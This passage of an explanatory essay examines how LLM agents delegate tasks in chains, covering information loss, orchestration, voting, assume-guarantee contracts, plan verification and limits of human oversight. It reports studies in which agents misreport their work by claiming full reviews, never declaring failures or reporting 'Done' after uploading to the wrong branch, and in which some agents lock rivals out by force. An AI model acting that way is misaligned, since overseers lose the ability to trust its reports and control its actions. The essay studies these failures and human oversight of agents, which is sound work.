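Agents in this experiment had nothing to check the message against. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), agents assessing politicians also had their own evidence. An injected slant shifted the third agent's assessment less than half as much as the first agent's, though the effect didn't disappear. This suggests loss doesn't have to accumulate as Williamson assumed. If the third agent in the billing move could read the firm's rules on invoices, it might notice that its contract was wrong.

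*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Williamson's arithmetic to agents. If each handoff loses 3% of the intent, five handoffs lose about 14% and ten lose about 26%. The 3% is an assumption for illustration. The experiments suggest that no single figure fits all agents, since the loss depends on the model, the wording, the task and the evidence available.

### What reports leave out

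A report has to be short to be useful, and agents leave out most of what they did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with their logs and found that the reports mentioned about one action in eleven, regardless of how well the session went.

Whether the report mentions the gaps matters more. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents by giving them sets of files to review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59 to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files.

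More capable agents don't necessarily report their failures more reliably. *CURA* (2026) compares two agents on 361 computer tasks. The weaker agent failed 248 tasks and declared failure 142 times, while the stronger one failed 71 and never declared failure. The two agents use different models, so something other than ability may explain the difference. Either way, an orchestrator can't conclude that every task succeeded just because no agent reported a failure.

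A report can also describe real work and still be wrong about the result. In a case from *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), an agent merged code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the code to the wrong branch, so the requested change never reached the right one.

Hidden failures can also waste the parent's effort. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a search agent that couldn't open a page because the website bans automated visitors. The agent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same ban. In another case, the orchestrator rejected correct information. The sub-agent reported that a novel came out in 2016, but the orchestrator thought it was 2022 and concluded, "Subagent is wrong."

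A contract can reduce some of these losses by requiring separate entries for skipped items, failed steps and unresolved doubts. The third agent would then record its uncertainty about the 12 invoices in its own entry, which the agents above it could copy instead of summarising. But an agent that doesn't notice a problem, or doesn't admit to it, will leave the entry empty.

### Combining the results

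The orchestrator still has to combine the results, even when the reports are accurate and the sub-goals don't conflict. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 samples from eight types of task, including finding the cause of a software failure and writing a survey of several papers. The orchestrators couldn't use tools or do the work themselves, and they saw only part of the task's material.

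A language model then judged how well each orchestrator split the task, delegated the parts and combined the results. Orchestrators consistently scored lowest on combining results, and weaker models did particularly badly at it. The judge marked orchestrators down for errors such as ignoring a returned result or trusting one sub-agent despite conflicting evidence.

The order varied by task, and in mathematics, splitting the problem was hardest. The judge's scores for combining agreed only partly with a person's (correlation 0.73). The best orchestrator was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models. Gao and colleagues improved its results by giving it lessons from earlier runs. Its score for long texts rose from 48.2 to 54.7, but those earlier runs were on the same benchmark.

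Anthropic found a related weakness in groups without an orchestrator. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, so the group needed facts that only one agent knew to identify the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. To choose correctly, the agents had to share what only they knew and persuade the others to take it seriously.

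Over 400 trials per model, groups of most models chose correctly in only 17 to 36% of cases, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Groups of Mythos 5, the best model tested, reached about 85%. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the agents could judge the evidence but failed to combine it.

An orchestrator can run into the same problem. Suppose four of the five billing agents report that the inventory is complete, and one mentions a folder of scanned invoices. If the orchestrator sides with the majority, it will dismiss the report that matters. It would do better to ask for the evidence behind each report, or to give a single agent all the relevant facts if they fit in its context.

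### When small errors multiply

Williamson's α describes what happens along one path from the top of the tree to the bottom. A goal may also depend on every task in the graph, in which case the number of tasks matters as well as the depth. Take the full three-level tree of 156 tasks. If each task has a 99% chance of being right, errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance that all of them are right is:

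0.99^156 ≈ 0.21

If agents get each task right 99% of the time, the whole graph is correct only about one time in five. Raising that to 99% would require getting each task right about 99.994% of the time.

Correcting errors is usually easier than avoiding them this reliably. If checks lead agents to fix nine out of ten errors, the error rate per task falls from 1% to 0.1%, and the chance of a perfect result rises to 86%. Many errors also do little damage, such as a wrong heading in a monthly report, which doesn't make the move a failure.

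### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used correction to complete a much longer task. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure.

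MAKER gave each move to separate agents running GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now outdated model:

1. Each agent received the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the new position.
2. The software discarded answers that were too long or wrongly formatted, since these were often signs of confusion.
3. It collected answers until one was ahead of every other by three votes, and used that answer for the next move.

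If an agent is right with probability p, and all wrong agents give the same wrong answer, the probability that the right answer wins by k votes is:

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 times. Voting on each of the 156 tasks would raise the chance of getting them all right from 21% to 99.98%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. But the steps have to be small. If each agent made many moves at once, two agents would rarely give identical answers, and the expected cost would rise exponentially with the number of moves per agent.

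The method suits tasks with a known procedure and small steps, where the right answer is more likely than any wrong one and software can tell whether two answers match. In the billing move, agents could vote on whether an old record is an invoice or a draft. Voting on a new report layout wouldn't work, because two good layouts will rarely be identical. Agents could vote on whether to start the switch-over, but only one of them should carry it out.

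Meyerson and colleagues gave the agents the strategy in advance, so the experiment tested how reliably they followed a plan, not whether they could make one. The researchers acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the puzzle. In early trials, agents also split large multiplications recursively and voted on how to split them, with promising results, but that task is much simpler than planning a database move. Voting also does not repair a faulty contract. If three agents are told to skip unreadable invoices, all three will skip them.

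### When agents make the same choice

Voting also depends on agents making different mistakes. In a trial of 10,000 moves, GPT-4.1-mini got no move wrong in both of two runs. During the full puzzle, however, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce, and one move took 18 rounds to decide. Discarding confused answers reduced these shared errors.

In more open-ended tasks, agents can make very similar choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents running the same model at the same time to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their copy of the code. When it asked each agent in another group to create something impressive, over half built either a compiler or a program that renders images by tracing rays of light, even though they could have discussed their plans with one another.

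Similar agents are therefore likely to misread an ambiguous contract in the same way, and agents that check each other's work can share the misreading too. If the contract doesn't specify whether cancelled invoices count, every agent might leave them out, and a vote would be unanimous. The 21% figure assumes independent errors, so it doesn't apply here. Shared errors can raise the chance of a perfect result above 21%, but when an error does occur, it may affect many tasks at once.

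Anthropic expects more variety among agents with different models and histories. The firm could use several models for important decisions, but they will all overlook the scanned invoices if they receive the same incomplete inventory.

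## Whether the completed parts achieve the goal

The billing move can fail even if no information is lost between the levels and every agent understands its contract, does the work and reports truthfully, because fulfilling all five sub-contracts may not amount to what the manager asked for. A test of the copied data can show that the copying agent met its contract, but someone also has to work out whether the contracts together are enough to achieve the goal.

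Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, proposes an output contract for each node and another for the whole plan. The paper reports no experiments. Engineers who build cars and aircraft have a more developed theory of how the two levels relate.

### What a part assumes and what it guarantees

A car manufacturer buys subsystems from many suppliers and has to make them work together. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) reports that such projects often fail because a supplier never received a full description of the conditions its part would face, such as interference through shared resources. The problem tends to surface late, when the manufacturer combines the parts. In a 2008 industry survey cited in the paper, the share of delayed tasks in the car industry was 63% for integration, testing and verification, compared with 30% for architecture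 and specification.

Their remedy is a contract that states what a part may rely on as well as what it must deliver. The seven-part contract between agents has no separate entry for such assumptions. In symbols, an assume-guarantee contract is a pair:

C = (A, G)

A and G are sets of behaviours, where a behaviour is one possible course of events from start to finish. A contains every behaviour in which the surroundings do what the part relies on. G contains every behaviour in which the part delivers the required result. If M is the set of behaviours the part allows, it meets its contract when:

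A ∩ M ⊆ G

A part meets its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the contract requires nothing of the part. For example, a courier who promises delivery by noon if the parcel is ready at nine doesn't break that promise by delivering late when the parcel isn't ready until eleven. Engineers make this explicit by replacing G with G ∪ ¬A, which means that either the guarantee holds or an assumption has failed. This is called saturation. It doesn't change which parts meet the contract, but it makes contracts easier to compare. The guarantees in the formulas below are all saturated.

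### When sub-contracts add up to the parent contract

One contract refines another if it can safely take the other's place. It must work in at least the same circumstances and promise at least as much:

C′ ⪯ C if A′ ⊇ A and G′ ⊆ G

A smaller G is a stronger promise because it permits fewer outcomes, so a limit of three minutes of downtime refines a limit of four. But a contract to copy every invoice whose date is readable doesn't refine a contract to copy every invoice, because it adds the assumption that the date is readable. The 12 invoices with unreadable dates could therefore go missing without anyone breaking the last contract in the chain.

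To compare a whole set of sub-contracts with their parent, engineers first compose them into one. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the formula for any number of contracts:

G = G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ

A = (A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ) ∪ ¬G

The whole system guarantees everything its parts guarantee. Its surroundings must satisfy every part's assumptions, except those the parts already satisfy for one another. The term ¬G provides this exception. The result is the strongest contract that the system is certain to meet if each part meets its own contract.

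A split is sound if this composed contract refines the parent's contract (A₀, G₀). Substituting the formulas into the definition of refinement gives two conditions:

A₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ⊆ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

A₀ ∩ G₁ ∩ … ∩ Gₙ ⊆ G₀

If the parent's assumptions hold and every sub-agent keeps its contract, the conditions each task relies on must also hold, and the parent's goal must be achieved.

These conditions also expose circular promises. Suppose the copying agent guarantees a complete copy if the billing program has stopped issuing invoices, and the agent in charge of the program guarantees to stop it once the copy is complete. If neither acts, both have kept their contracts, because neither assumption came true. The two contracts allow this standstill, so the first condition fails.

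The theory suits recursive delegation because engineers can check each split separately. *Contract Theories* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2015) calls this property independent implementability. If a supplier replaces its contract with sub-contracts that refine it, the whole still refines the original goal, and the other suppliers don't need to know about the change. In the full tree of 156 tasks, 31 tasks are each split into five. If all 31 splits are sound and all 125 leaves meet their contracts, the manager's goal follows, and no check involves more than six contracts.

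Each check can still take a lot of work. Benveniste and colleagues wrote formal requirements for a simple parking garage and automatically derived the suppliers' sub-contracts from them. Even this example was much too complex to handle without software.

### Three interruptions of under four minutes

In the billing move, suppose three tasks each interrupt the service: copying the last few changes, installing the adapted program and redirecting customers to the new database. The orchestrator allows four minutes for each. They take 3 minutes 40 seconds, 3 minutes 50 seconds and 3 minutes 30 seconds, so every agent passes its test, but the service is down for 11 minutes in total, one more than the manager allowed.

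Let d₁, d₂ and d₃ be the three interruptions in minutes and D the total. If they happen one after another and nothing else stops the service, the contracts guarantee:

D = d₁ + d₂ + d₃ ≤ 4 + 4 + 4 = 12

The goal requires D ≤ 10, but the sub-contracts allow outcomes that violate this, including the actual 11 minutes, so the second condition fails. The orchestrator could have found this by adding three numbers before any agent started.

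The simplest fix is to require a stronger guarantee from each task. If each of the three tasks has a limit of three minutes, the total is at most nine, which is within the ten-minute limit. Unequal limits, such as five, three and two minutes, also work as long as they add up to no more than ten. Ye and Tan's conservation law is the same rule applied to tokens.

The orchestrator could also keep the four-minute limits and add a guarantee that two of the interruptions happen at the same time, which limits the total to eight minutes. But agents can install the program during the final copy only if neither step needs the other to finish first, so this repair adds that assumption to both contracts.

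Either way, the calculation holds only if nothing else stops the service. If the agent that translates the schema restarts the database for two minutes, total downtime rises from nine minutes (three interruptions of three minutes each) to 11. Every other task therefore needs a guarantee that it causes no downtime.

Car manufacturers have a similar problem with computing time. Under Autosar, an automotive software standard, engineers first design functions without regard to the hardware and only later give each a time budget. Benveniste and colleagues say that a lack of formal support makes this step difficult, and they adapted assume-guarantee contracts to it. Time is hard to divide among contracts because whether one task finishes on time depends on how much time the others use.

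### An exporter in cents and an importer in euros

In another failure, the limits are fine but two agents interpret the same number differently. The old database stores amounts in whole cents, so an invoice for €49.90 appears as 4990. One agent writes a program that exports the amounts to a file, and another writes one that imports them into the new database, which stores them in euros.

| Program | Assumes | Guarantees |
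|---|---|---|
| Exporter | The old database is readable | The file contains every amount, in whole cents |
| Importer | The file contains amounts in euros | The new database contains every amount correctly |

The exporter passes its test because its file matches the old database, which stores amounts in cents. The importer passes because the agent tested it on a sample file with amounts in euros. When the two are run together, they turn a €49.90 invoice into one for €4,990.

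A record count wouldn't reveal the error, and a checksum might not either. Both databases contain the number 4990, so a checksum computed from the number alone is the same in both. Comparing what a customer owes in each system would reveal the error.

The first condition fails here. The exporter guarantees amounts in cents, but the importer assumes they are in euros, so no file can satisfy both. The importer's guarantee applies only if its assumption holds, so nothing ensures that the amounts are correct. In practice, the importer's contract would probably include only "store every amount in the file", and its author would have taken euros for granted. Writing the assumption down makes the mismatch visible before the programs run.

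Changing one contract is enough. The exporter can guarantee amounts in euros with two decimal places, or the importer can assume cents and divide by 100, but not both. If the exporter writes 49.90 and the importer divides it by 100, the customer receives an invoice for 50 cents. A more reliable solution is for the exporter to guarantee a unit label in the file and for the importer to reject any file without one.

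After the repair, the exporter's guarantee satisfies the importer's assumption. *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023) explains that the composed contract can then omit this assumption. The manager only has to ensure that the old database is readable, and doesn't need to know that a file passes between the two programs.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

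No added assumption can help if the required results are incompatible. In an August 2026 experiment, Anthropic told three agents running the same model to move the same server program to a new programming language, but gave each a different target language. None of the agents knew about the others at the start. Any of them could have succeeded alone, but no outcome would have fulfilled all three instructions.

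Anthropic ran this 120 times per model, for four hours each, and sorted the endings into four groups: one agent locked the others out by force, all but one gave up, all three agreed on a truce, or the conflict remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or remained unsettled. More capable models didn't consistently avoid force, since some runs with Mythos models reached a truce only after one agent had locked out the others.

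Agents that reached a truce didn't fulfil their instructions either. In many of these runs, they explained the conflict and asked for a person to intervene. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their users had set. Testing each finished program would not have revealed the conflict, but comparing the three instructions beforehand would have.

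Even if all the contracts are compatible, a harmful whole can consist of parts that each look acceptable.

### Checking a finished plan against its original task

The checks so far compare contracts before the work begins. An auditor may instead receive a finished list of actions and have to decide whether it validly carries out the original task. In hierarchical planning, the exact version of this problem is called plan verification. The verifier must decide whether the task-splitting methods that engineers have approved could have produced the list.

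Without a hierarchy, verification is easy because a program only has to replay the actions in order and check the final state. But an approved method may also require steps that can't be detected from the final state, such as a second comparison of the records before the switch-over. The verifier then has to determine which split each action came from.

Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that deciding whether a plan can be produced by repeatedly splitting the original task is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed sequence of splits, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

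Their proof translates a known NP-complete puzzle into plan verification. Imagine five junctions connected by six streets. Is it possible to choose three junctions so that every street has a chosen junction at one end? The plan to verify contains six identical actions for each junction, 30 in all. The methods split the original task into three kinds of sub-task:

- Two "leave out" tasks, each of which becomes all six actions of one junction.
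- Six street tasks, one per street, each of which becomes a single action of the junction at either end.
- Twelve filler tasks, each of which becomes a single action of any junction.

Together these produce 12 + 6 + 12 = 30 actions, as required. The "leave out" tasks use up every action of two junctions, so the street tasks must use actions from the other three, which is possible only if every street ends at one of those three. The plan is therefore valid exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that is fast for all plans would also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

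The actions in this proof change nothing and can happen in any order, and no task splits more than twice on the way down, so the difficulty comes entirely from working out which action belongs to which task. In the billing move, an agent might read the invoices table while listing the data, copying it or testing the program, and the log entry would look the same each time. If each of 30 log entries could belong to either of two tasks, there would be about a billion ways to assign them.

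The problem becomes tractable if every method prescribes a fixed order. Verification then works like parsing a sentence, and the time needed grows at most with the cube of the length of the sequence being checked. But, again, agents then can't work in parallel.

Methods written with variables, such as "copy table x", make verification harder. In *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) proved that verification is then PSPACE-complete if every method contains at least one sub-task, and EXPTIME-complete if a method may contain none. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. No algorithm can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size.

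These results describe the worst case, and many actual plans are easier to verify. *This Is a Solution! (... but Is It though?)* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2017) presents the first verifier for hierarchical plans, which confirmed valid plans for all 101 test problems, each in under 451 seconds. But the plans had at most about 35 actions, and it took up to 1,123 seconds to reject some invalid plans that differed from a valid one by a single action.

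### Keeping a record of the splits

Most of this search is unnecessary if the planner records how it split the task. The verifier then checks that each split followed an approved method and that the resulting actions match the plan. *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems* (Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues, 2022) states that verification with this record takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For this reason, the organisers of the 2020 International Planning Competition required planners to submit their splits.

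Without the record, verifiers are less dependable. Höller and colleagues turned verification into a planning problem and gave existing planners ten minutes to check each plan. On plans without a fixed order, one planner confirmed 99% of the valid plans but recognised only 46% of the invalid ones. Another confirmed 90% of the valid plans and recognised 93% of the invalid ones.

The record of splits must distinguish between tasks with the same name. Behnke and colleagues showed that verification is still NP-complete with only a list of the splits, because the verifier has to work out which task is which. If the billing log records only that an agent split "copy a table" 200 times, the auditor can't tell which copy belongs to which request. Giving every task its own number and recording its parent's number removes the ambiguity.

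A record of how the goal was split is easy to keep during the work and difficult to reconstruct later. Planners often transform a problem before solving it and would have to undo those transformations to report the original splits. If another program shortens or reorders the finished plan, the record may no longer match it. Agents that change plans as they work, as in ReCAP, create the same problem unless they record each change.

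### Tasks stated in ordinary language

The conditions for a sound split and the proofs about verification don't carry over directly to contracts written in English. Refinement compares sets of behaviours, and *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) notes that a computer can decide whether one contract refines another only if it can decide whether one set contains another. "Lose no invoice" doesn't define a set of behaviours, so two reviewers who disagree about whether a draft counts as an invoice could reach opposite conclusions about the same split, even if both reason correctly.

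Without a fixed list of approved methods for splitting a goal, even a complete record is little help in judging whether the parts achieve it. The record might show that an agent divided the billing program into invoices, payments and monthly reports, but the auditor has no rule to check that division against, so they have to judge for themselves whether the three parts cover the whole program. They might forget that the old program also sent payment reminders.

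Agents are less predictable than the parts in the theory. Wei points out that classical scheduling assumes a task always produces the same output from the same input. A language model may produce different outputs, misinterpret the instruction or make something up, and a second attempt may have side effects that the first did not. Even if the contracts imply the goal, an agent that usually meets its contract makes success only likely.

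Some parts of a contract can still be exact. When a contract states limits in minutes of downtime, tokens or units of currency, and specifies file formats, a program can check that the limits add up and that one task's output matches the next task's input. These checks could catch both failures in the worked examples, so an orchestrator could prevent them without formalising the rest of its instructions.

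For the rest, an orchestrator can follow the same procedure without the mathematics. It lists what each task relies on and names the task or person that guarantees it. It then lists each requirement of the goal and names the guarantees that are meant to meet it. Benveniste and colleagues argue that thinking in terms of assumptions reveals incompatibilities early. They mention that industrial partners in a European research project praised contracts for improving their requirements, although praise from a project's own partners is fairly weak evidence.

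In the billing move, this procedure could expose the problem with the scanned invoices. The copying agent relies on the inventory to list every invoice the firm has, but the agent that made the inventory guarantees only that it lists everything in the old database. A reader who compares the two statements can see that nobody has guaranteed that the database contains every invoice. But the orchestrator must first think to write down the copying agent's assumption. If nobody has considered that invoices might exist elsewhere, the list of assumptions will have the same gap as the contracts.

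## How much of a task graph a person can check

A person needs only a few minutes to compare what the copying agent assumes with what the inventory guarantees, but a large graph contains hundreds of such statements. Suppose a reviewer spends three minutes on each task, enough to read a short contract and the report that came back:

| Graph | Tasks | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| The billing move | 9 | 27 minutes |
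| Five branches, three levels | 156 | 7.8 hours |
| Five branches, four levels | 781 | 39 hours |
| Five branches, five levels | 3,906 | 195 hours |

A reviewer can get through 156 tasks in a working day, but 3,906 tasks take almost five 40-hour weeks.

These figures don't include checking the dependencies. In the tree of 156 tasks, 31 tasks split into five parts each. Each set of five parts has ten pairs, which makes 310 pairs in total. Checking whether the tasks in each pair fit together would add about five hours at one minute per pair. Comparing every task in the graph with every other at the same rate would take about 200 hours.

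Revisions add to review time. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers who use agents. Some said they have to review all the code again after asking an agent for a fix, because it may have changed other parts too. If a reviewer reviews each of 156 tasks two more times, the total review time rises from 7.8 hours to more than 23.

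### Reading a task, understanding it and judging the split

A person may be able to read a contract in three minutes, but understanding it can take much longer. A manager can read "copy every record and compare checksums" in seconds but may not know, as a database engineer would, that the checksums can match even when cents have been mixed up with euros.

Developers in the interviews had this difficulty with agent-written code. One described their understanding of it as "very surface level" and needed quite some time even to change a font size. Another read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked.

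Judging whether an agent split a task correctly is harder still. The reviewer has to consider the parent's contract together with those of its five parts, and think of anything all six leave out, such as the old billing program's payment reminders.

### Span of control

Organisation researchers call the number of employees one manager can supervise effectively the span of control. Tomašev and colleagues apply the idea to AI and ask how many agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. They don't give a number, and the research they cite suggests that there is no universal one. The right span depends on the goal, the field, and how much the organisation values reliability compared with low costs. A manager can therefore supervise more agents if the work is routine and mistakes do little harm.

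If each supervisor can handle five subordinates, a tree with 125 leaves needs 31 supervisors. In recursive delegation, these supervisors are agents rather than the people a traditional firm would use. The human manager therefore supervises only the orchestrator directly and depends on agents for information about everything else.

The manager may still be legally responsible for all of it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that agents act too fast and too often for the responsible person to supervise them, especially when one person answers for many agents. It cites research by Zhu and colleagues, who found the problem worst for tasks that are easy to do but hard to verify.

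### How many agents one person can attend to

Researchers who study how people control robots estimate a similar limit, called fan-out, from neglect time and interaction time. Neglect time is how long a robot can work well without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to it.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose an agent can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs four minutes of the manager's attention. While the first agent works, the manager can attend to five others, so the fan-out is 20/4 + 1 = 6.

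The fan-out depends heavily on how long agents can work alone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of this for Claude Code by measuring how long Claude works before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. In the months around the start of 2026, the median stretch lasted about 45 seconds, and one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. If each stretch needed four minutes of a person's attention afterward, the fan-out would be 1.2 for 45-second stretches and 12 for 45-minute stretches.

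A fan-out of six is an upper limit, because it leaves the manager no spare time and assumes that the agents need attention one at a time. If all six need it at once, the last one waits 20 minutes. If the time an agent works alone and the time the manager spends on it both vary randomly around the same averages (following exponential distributions), queueing theory gives an average wait of nearly six minutes, and the six agents get through about a fifth less work than if they took turns.

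Dependencies make the delays worse. If the agent translating the schema needs a decision, the agents that copy the data and adapt the program have to wait too. A change to the schema can also lead several agents to ask questions at once. A manager who returns to an agent after 20 minutes also has to remember what it was doing. If that adds two minutes to each interaction, the fan-out falls from six to about four.

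Agents can reduce the load on a person by asking fewer questions, but each agent would need to know what the others are asking. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a person who is only sometimes available and answers at most one question at a time. In its example, two coding agents pause at the same time, and one asks which time zone defines a business day. If an agent asks something it could have looked up, it may delay a question that only the person can answer.

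People also supervise less well when they have to watch several systems. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews studies of people monitoring vehicles, robots and software agents, and reports that performance declines under time pressure. People who only monitor a system detect failures later than those who operate it, and they need time to work out what happened before they can intervene. How well they take over depends strongly on the time available, often more than on their experience.

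### Plans that look right

A person who watches an agent may still miss its mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent that carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card. About half of the participants could edit the agent's plan before it started. In both the group that could edit the plan and the group that could not, about half could check and change individual actions while the agent worked.

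Three of the six original plans had flaws. In one task, the user wanted two currency trades, but the plan put both into a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left out a trade. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet when participants could edit the plan, only 10 to 13% of attempts completed both trades correctly.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. When the original plan was good, 75 to 97% judged this correctly, depending on the task and the group, but when it was flawed, 3 to 27% did. One participant wrote of the planning stage, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

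Editing lowered the quality of the three good plans from 5 to averages between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. Checking individual actions clearly helped on only one task, a trip to Japan, where the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. On that task, 22 to 23% of attempts succeeded when participants could intervene, compared with 3 to 6% when they couldn't. Averaged over all six tasks, neither editing plans nor checking actions made a significant difference to the success rate, though both required more mental effort.

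The agent ran on GPT-3.5, and a current model would make fewer of these mistakes. The finding that participants trusted tidy but wrong plans may be less outdated, because better models also write more convincing plans.

### Mistakes behind a reasonable process

People can make the same error when they review finished work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants had the agent calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

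The second study compared ways of summarising the agent's work, including a flowchart of its steps and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised the error in 39% of cases with the flowchart and 65% with the list. This comparison is rough because the questions differed between the two displays. Many of those who accepted a wrong answer said that the agent's steps seemed reasonable.

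These reviews took much longer than the three minutes assumed above. Participants spent an average of six and a half minutes on each task with the flowchart and almost nine with the list, including thinking aloud and writing down their answers. Even at the faster rate, reviewing 156 tasks would take about 17 hours.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (by 0.85 standard deviations). These figures are imprecise because the study had only 12 participants, but they suggest that a clearer display can make people more confident in a wrong answer.

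### Approval fatigue

The manager can approve risky actions one at a time instead of reviewing the whole graph. This risks approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because they have approved so many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers in a coding environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

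If each of 156 agents sends one permission request, about two-thirds of the requests come after the fiftieth. The request to delete the old billing database would be among the last.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the manager. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the experiment to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check. But ordinary use also suggests that people tire of approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Users also approve 97% of requests, though this proves little by itself because most requests are harmless.

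A person's attention can also fade within one long task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* cites a small study in which four software engineers became less engaged as the work went on and overlooked details in the assistant's output.

In Anthropic's study of autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. The data don't include how many mistakes users caught or missed, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight.

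To step in at the right moment, a person also has to be watching. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents in real time, and some relied on cues such as an unusually long run. They gave agents small tasks, which made it easier to wait for the result. This works less well when an agent delegates its task to other agents, because the developer sees only the combined result.

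### Serious failures that are hard to notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) found that users generally expected the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). The researchers used a language model to find 6,623 reports of failures in Reddit posts, sorted the reports into 23 types, and showed examples to 73 experienced users, who each rated five types. The types rated as both more serious and harder to notice included bypassing a security control and giving sub-agents too many permissions.

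The ratings are people's expectations, and each type of failure received only 14 to 17 ratings, so the study doesn't establish how often people miss serious failures. It does suggest that their own experience is a poor guide. Users who had experienced a type of failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than did users who only considered it plausible, and only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure before they saw the examples.

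In 11.5% of the Reddit reports, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, for example by not following the plan the user had approved. This doesn't show how common the problem is, because people choose what to post. But the reports are a reason to doubt a shortcut that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among developers, who often treated an agent's plan as a reliable description of what it had done. Even if the manager approves a sound plan for the billing move, someone still has to check the finished work against it.

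### When people do catch mistakes

People supervise agents more successfully when they know the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task and looked for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests. By this measure, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions, while users with at least intermediate expertise succeeded in 28 to 33%. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices succeeded 4% of the time and experts 15%.

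The expertise that mattered was knowledge of the task, which need not include programming skill. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce and notices the month-end case it gets wrong. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate users, so the firm may not need a leading database expert to review its move.

These figures probably overstate the benefit of expertise. Claude treated corrections from a user as a sign of expertise, so users who caught mistakes were more likely to receive a high rating.

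Seeing a plan early also seems to help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some rejections may reflect a new preference rather than a mistake in the plan. Still, a plan shows how the steps relate to the goal, which a single command doesn't. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues they preferred to settle the design with the agent beforehand because changing the code later took more work.

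These results appear to conflict with those of He and colleagues, whose participants rarely recognised a flawed plan, possibly because Claude Code users review plans for their own projects, while the participants in the experiment worked on tasks that researchers had chosen. For example, a finance clerk who has searched the folder of scanned invoices would probably notice that the billing plan omits it, while an outsider would find the plan's five steps sensible.

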